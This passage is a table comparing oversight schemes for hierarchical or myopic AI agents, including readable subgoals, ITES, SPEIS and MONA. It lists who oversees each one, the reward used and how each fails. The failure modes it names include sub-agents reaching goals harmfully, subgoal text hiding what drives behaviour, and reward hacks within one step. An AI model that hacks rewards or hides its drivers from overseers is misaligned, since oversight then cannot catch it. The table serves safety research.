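| People judge the top level | top-level agent | people, for a few abstract choices | people at the top, subgoal rewards below | a sub-agent reaches its subgoal harmfully |
| People read written subgoals | high-level policy | a person, before the agent acts | task reward, sometimes with a subgoal reward | the text hides what drives the behaviour |
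| ITES | high-level policy | nobody, but training penalises unsafe subgoals | task reward, expected cost and distance to the subgoal | dangers missing from the cost, and harm during training |
| SPEIS | subgoal policy, in training only | nobody | how easy each half of the journey is | no subgoals to read when the agent acts |
| MONA | the agent | an overseer, in training and without seeing the outcome | immediate reward plus approval | hacks within one step, and good plans the overseer rejects |
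| MONA with a learned judge | the agent | classifiers, in training | difference between two estimated probabilities | errors in the classifiers, and too little useful behaviour so far |
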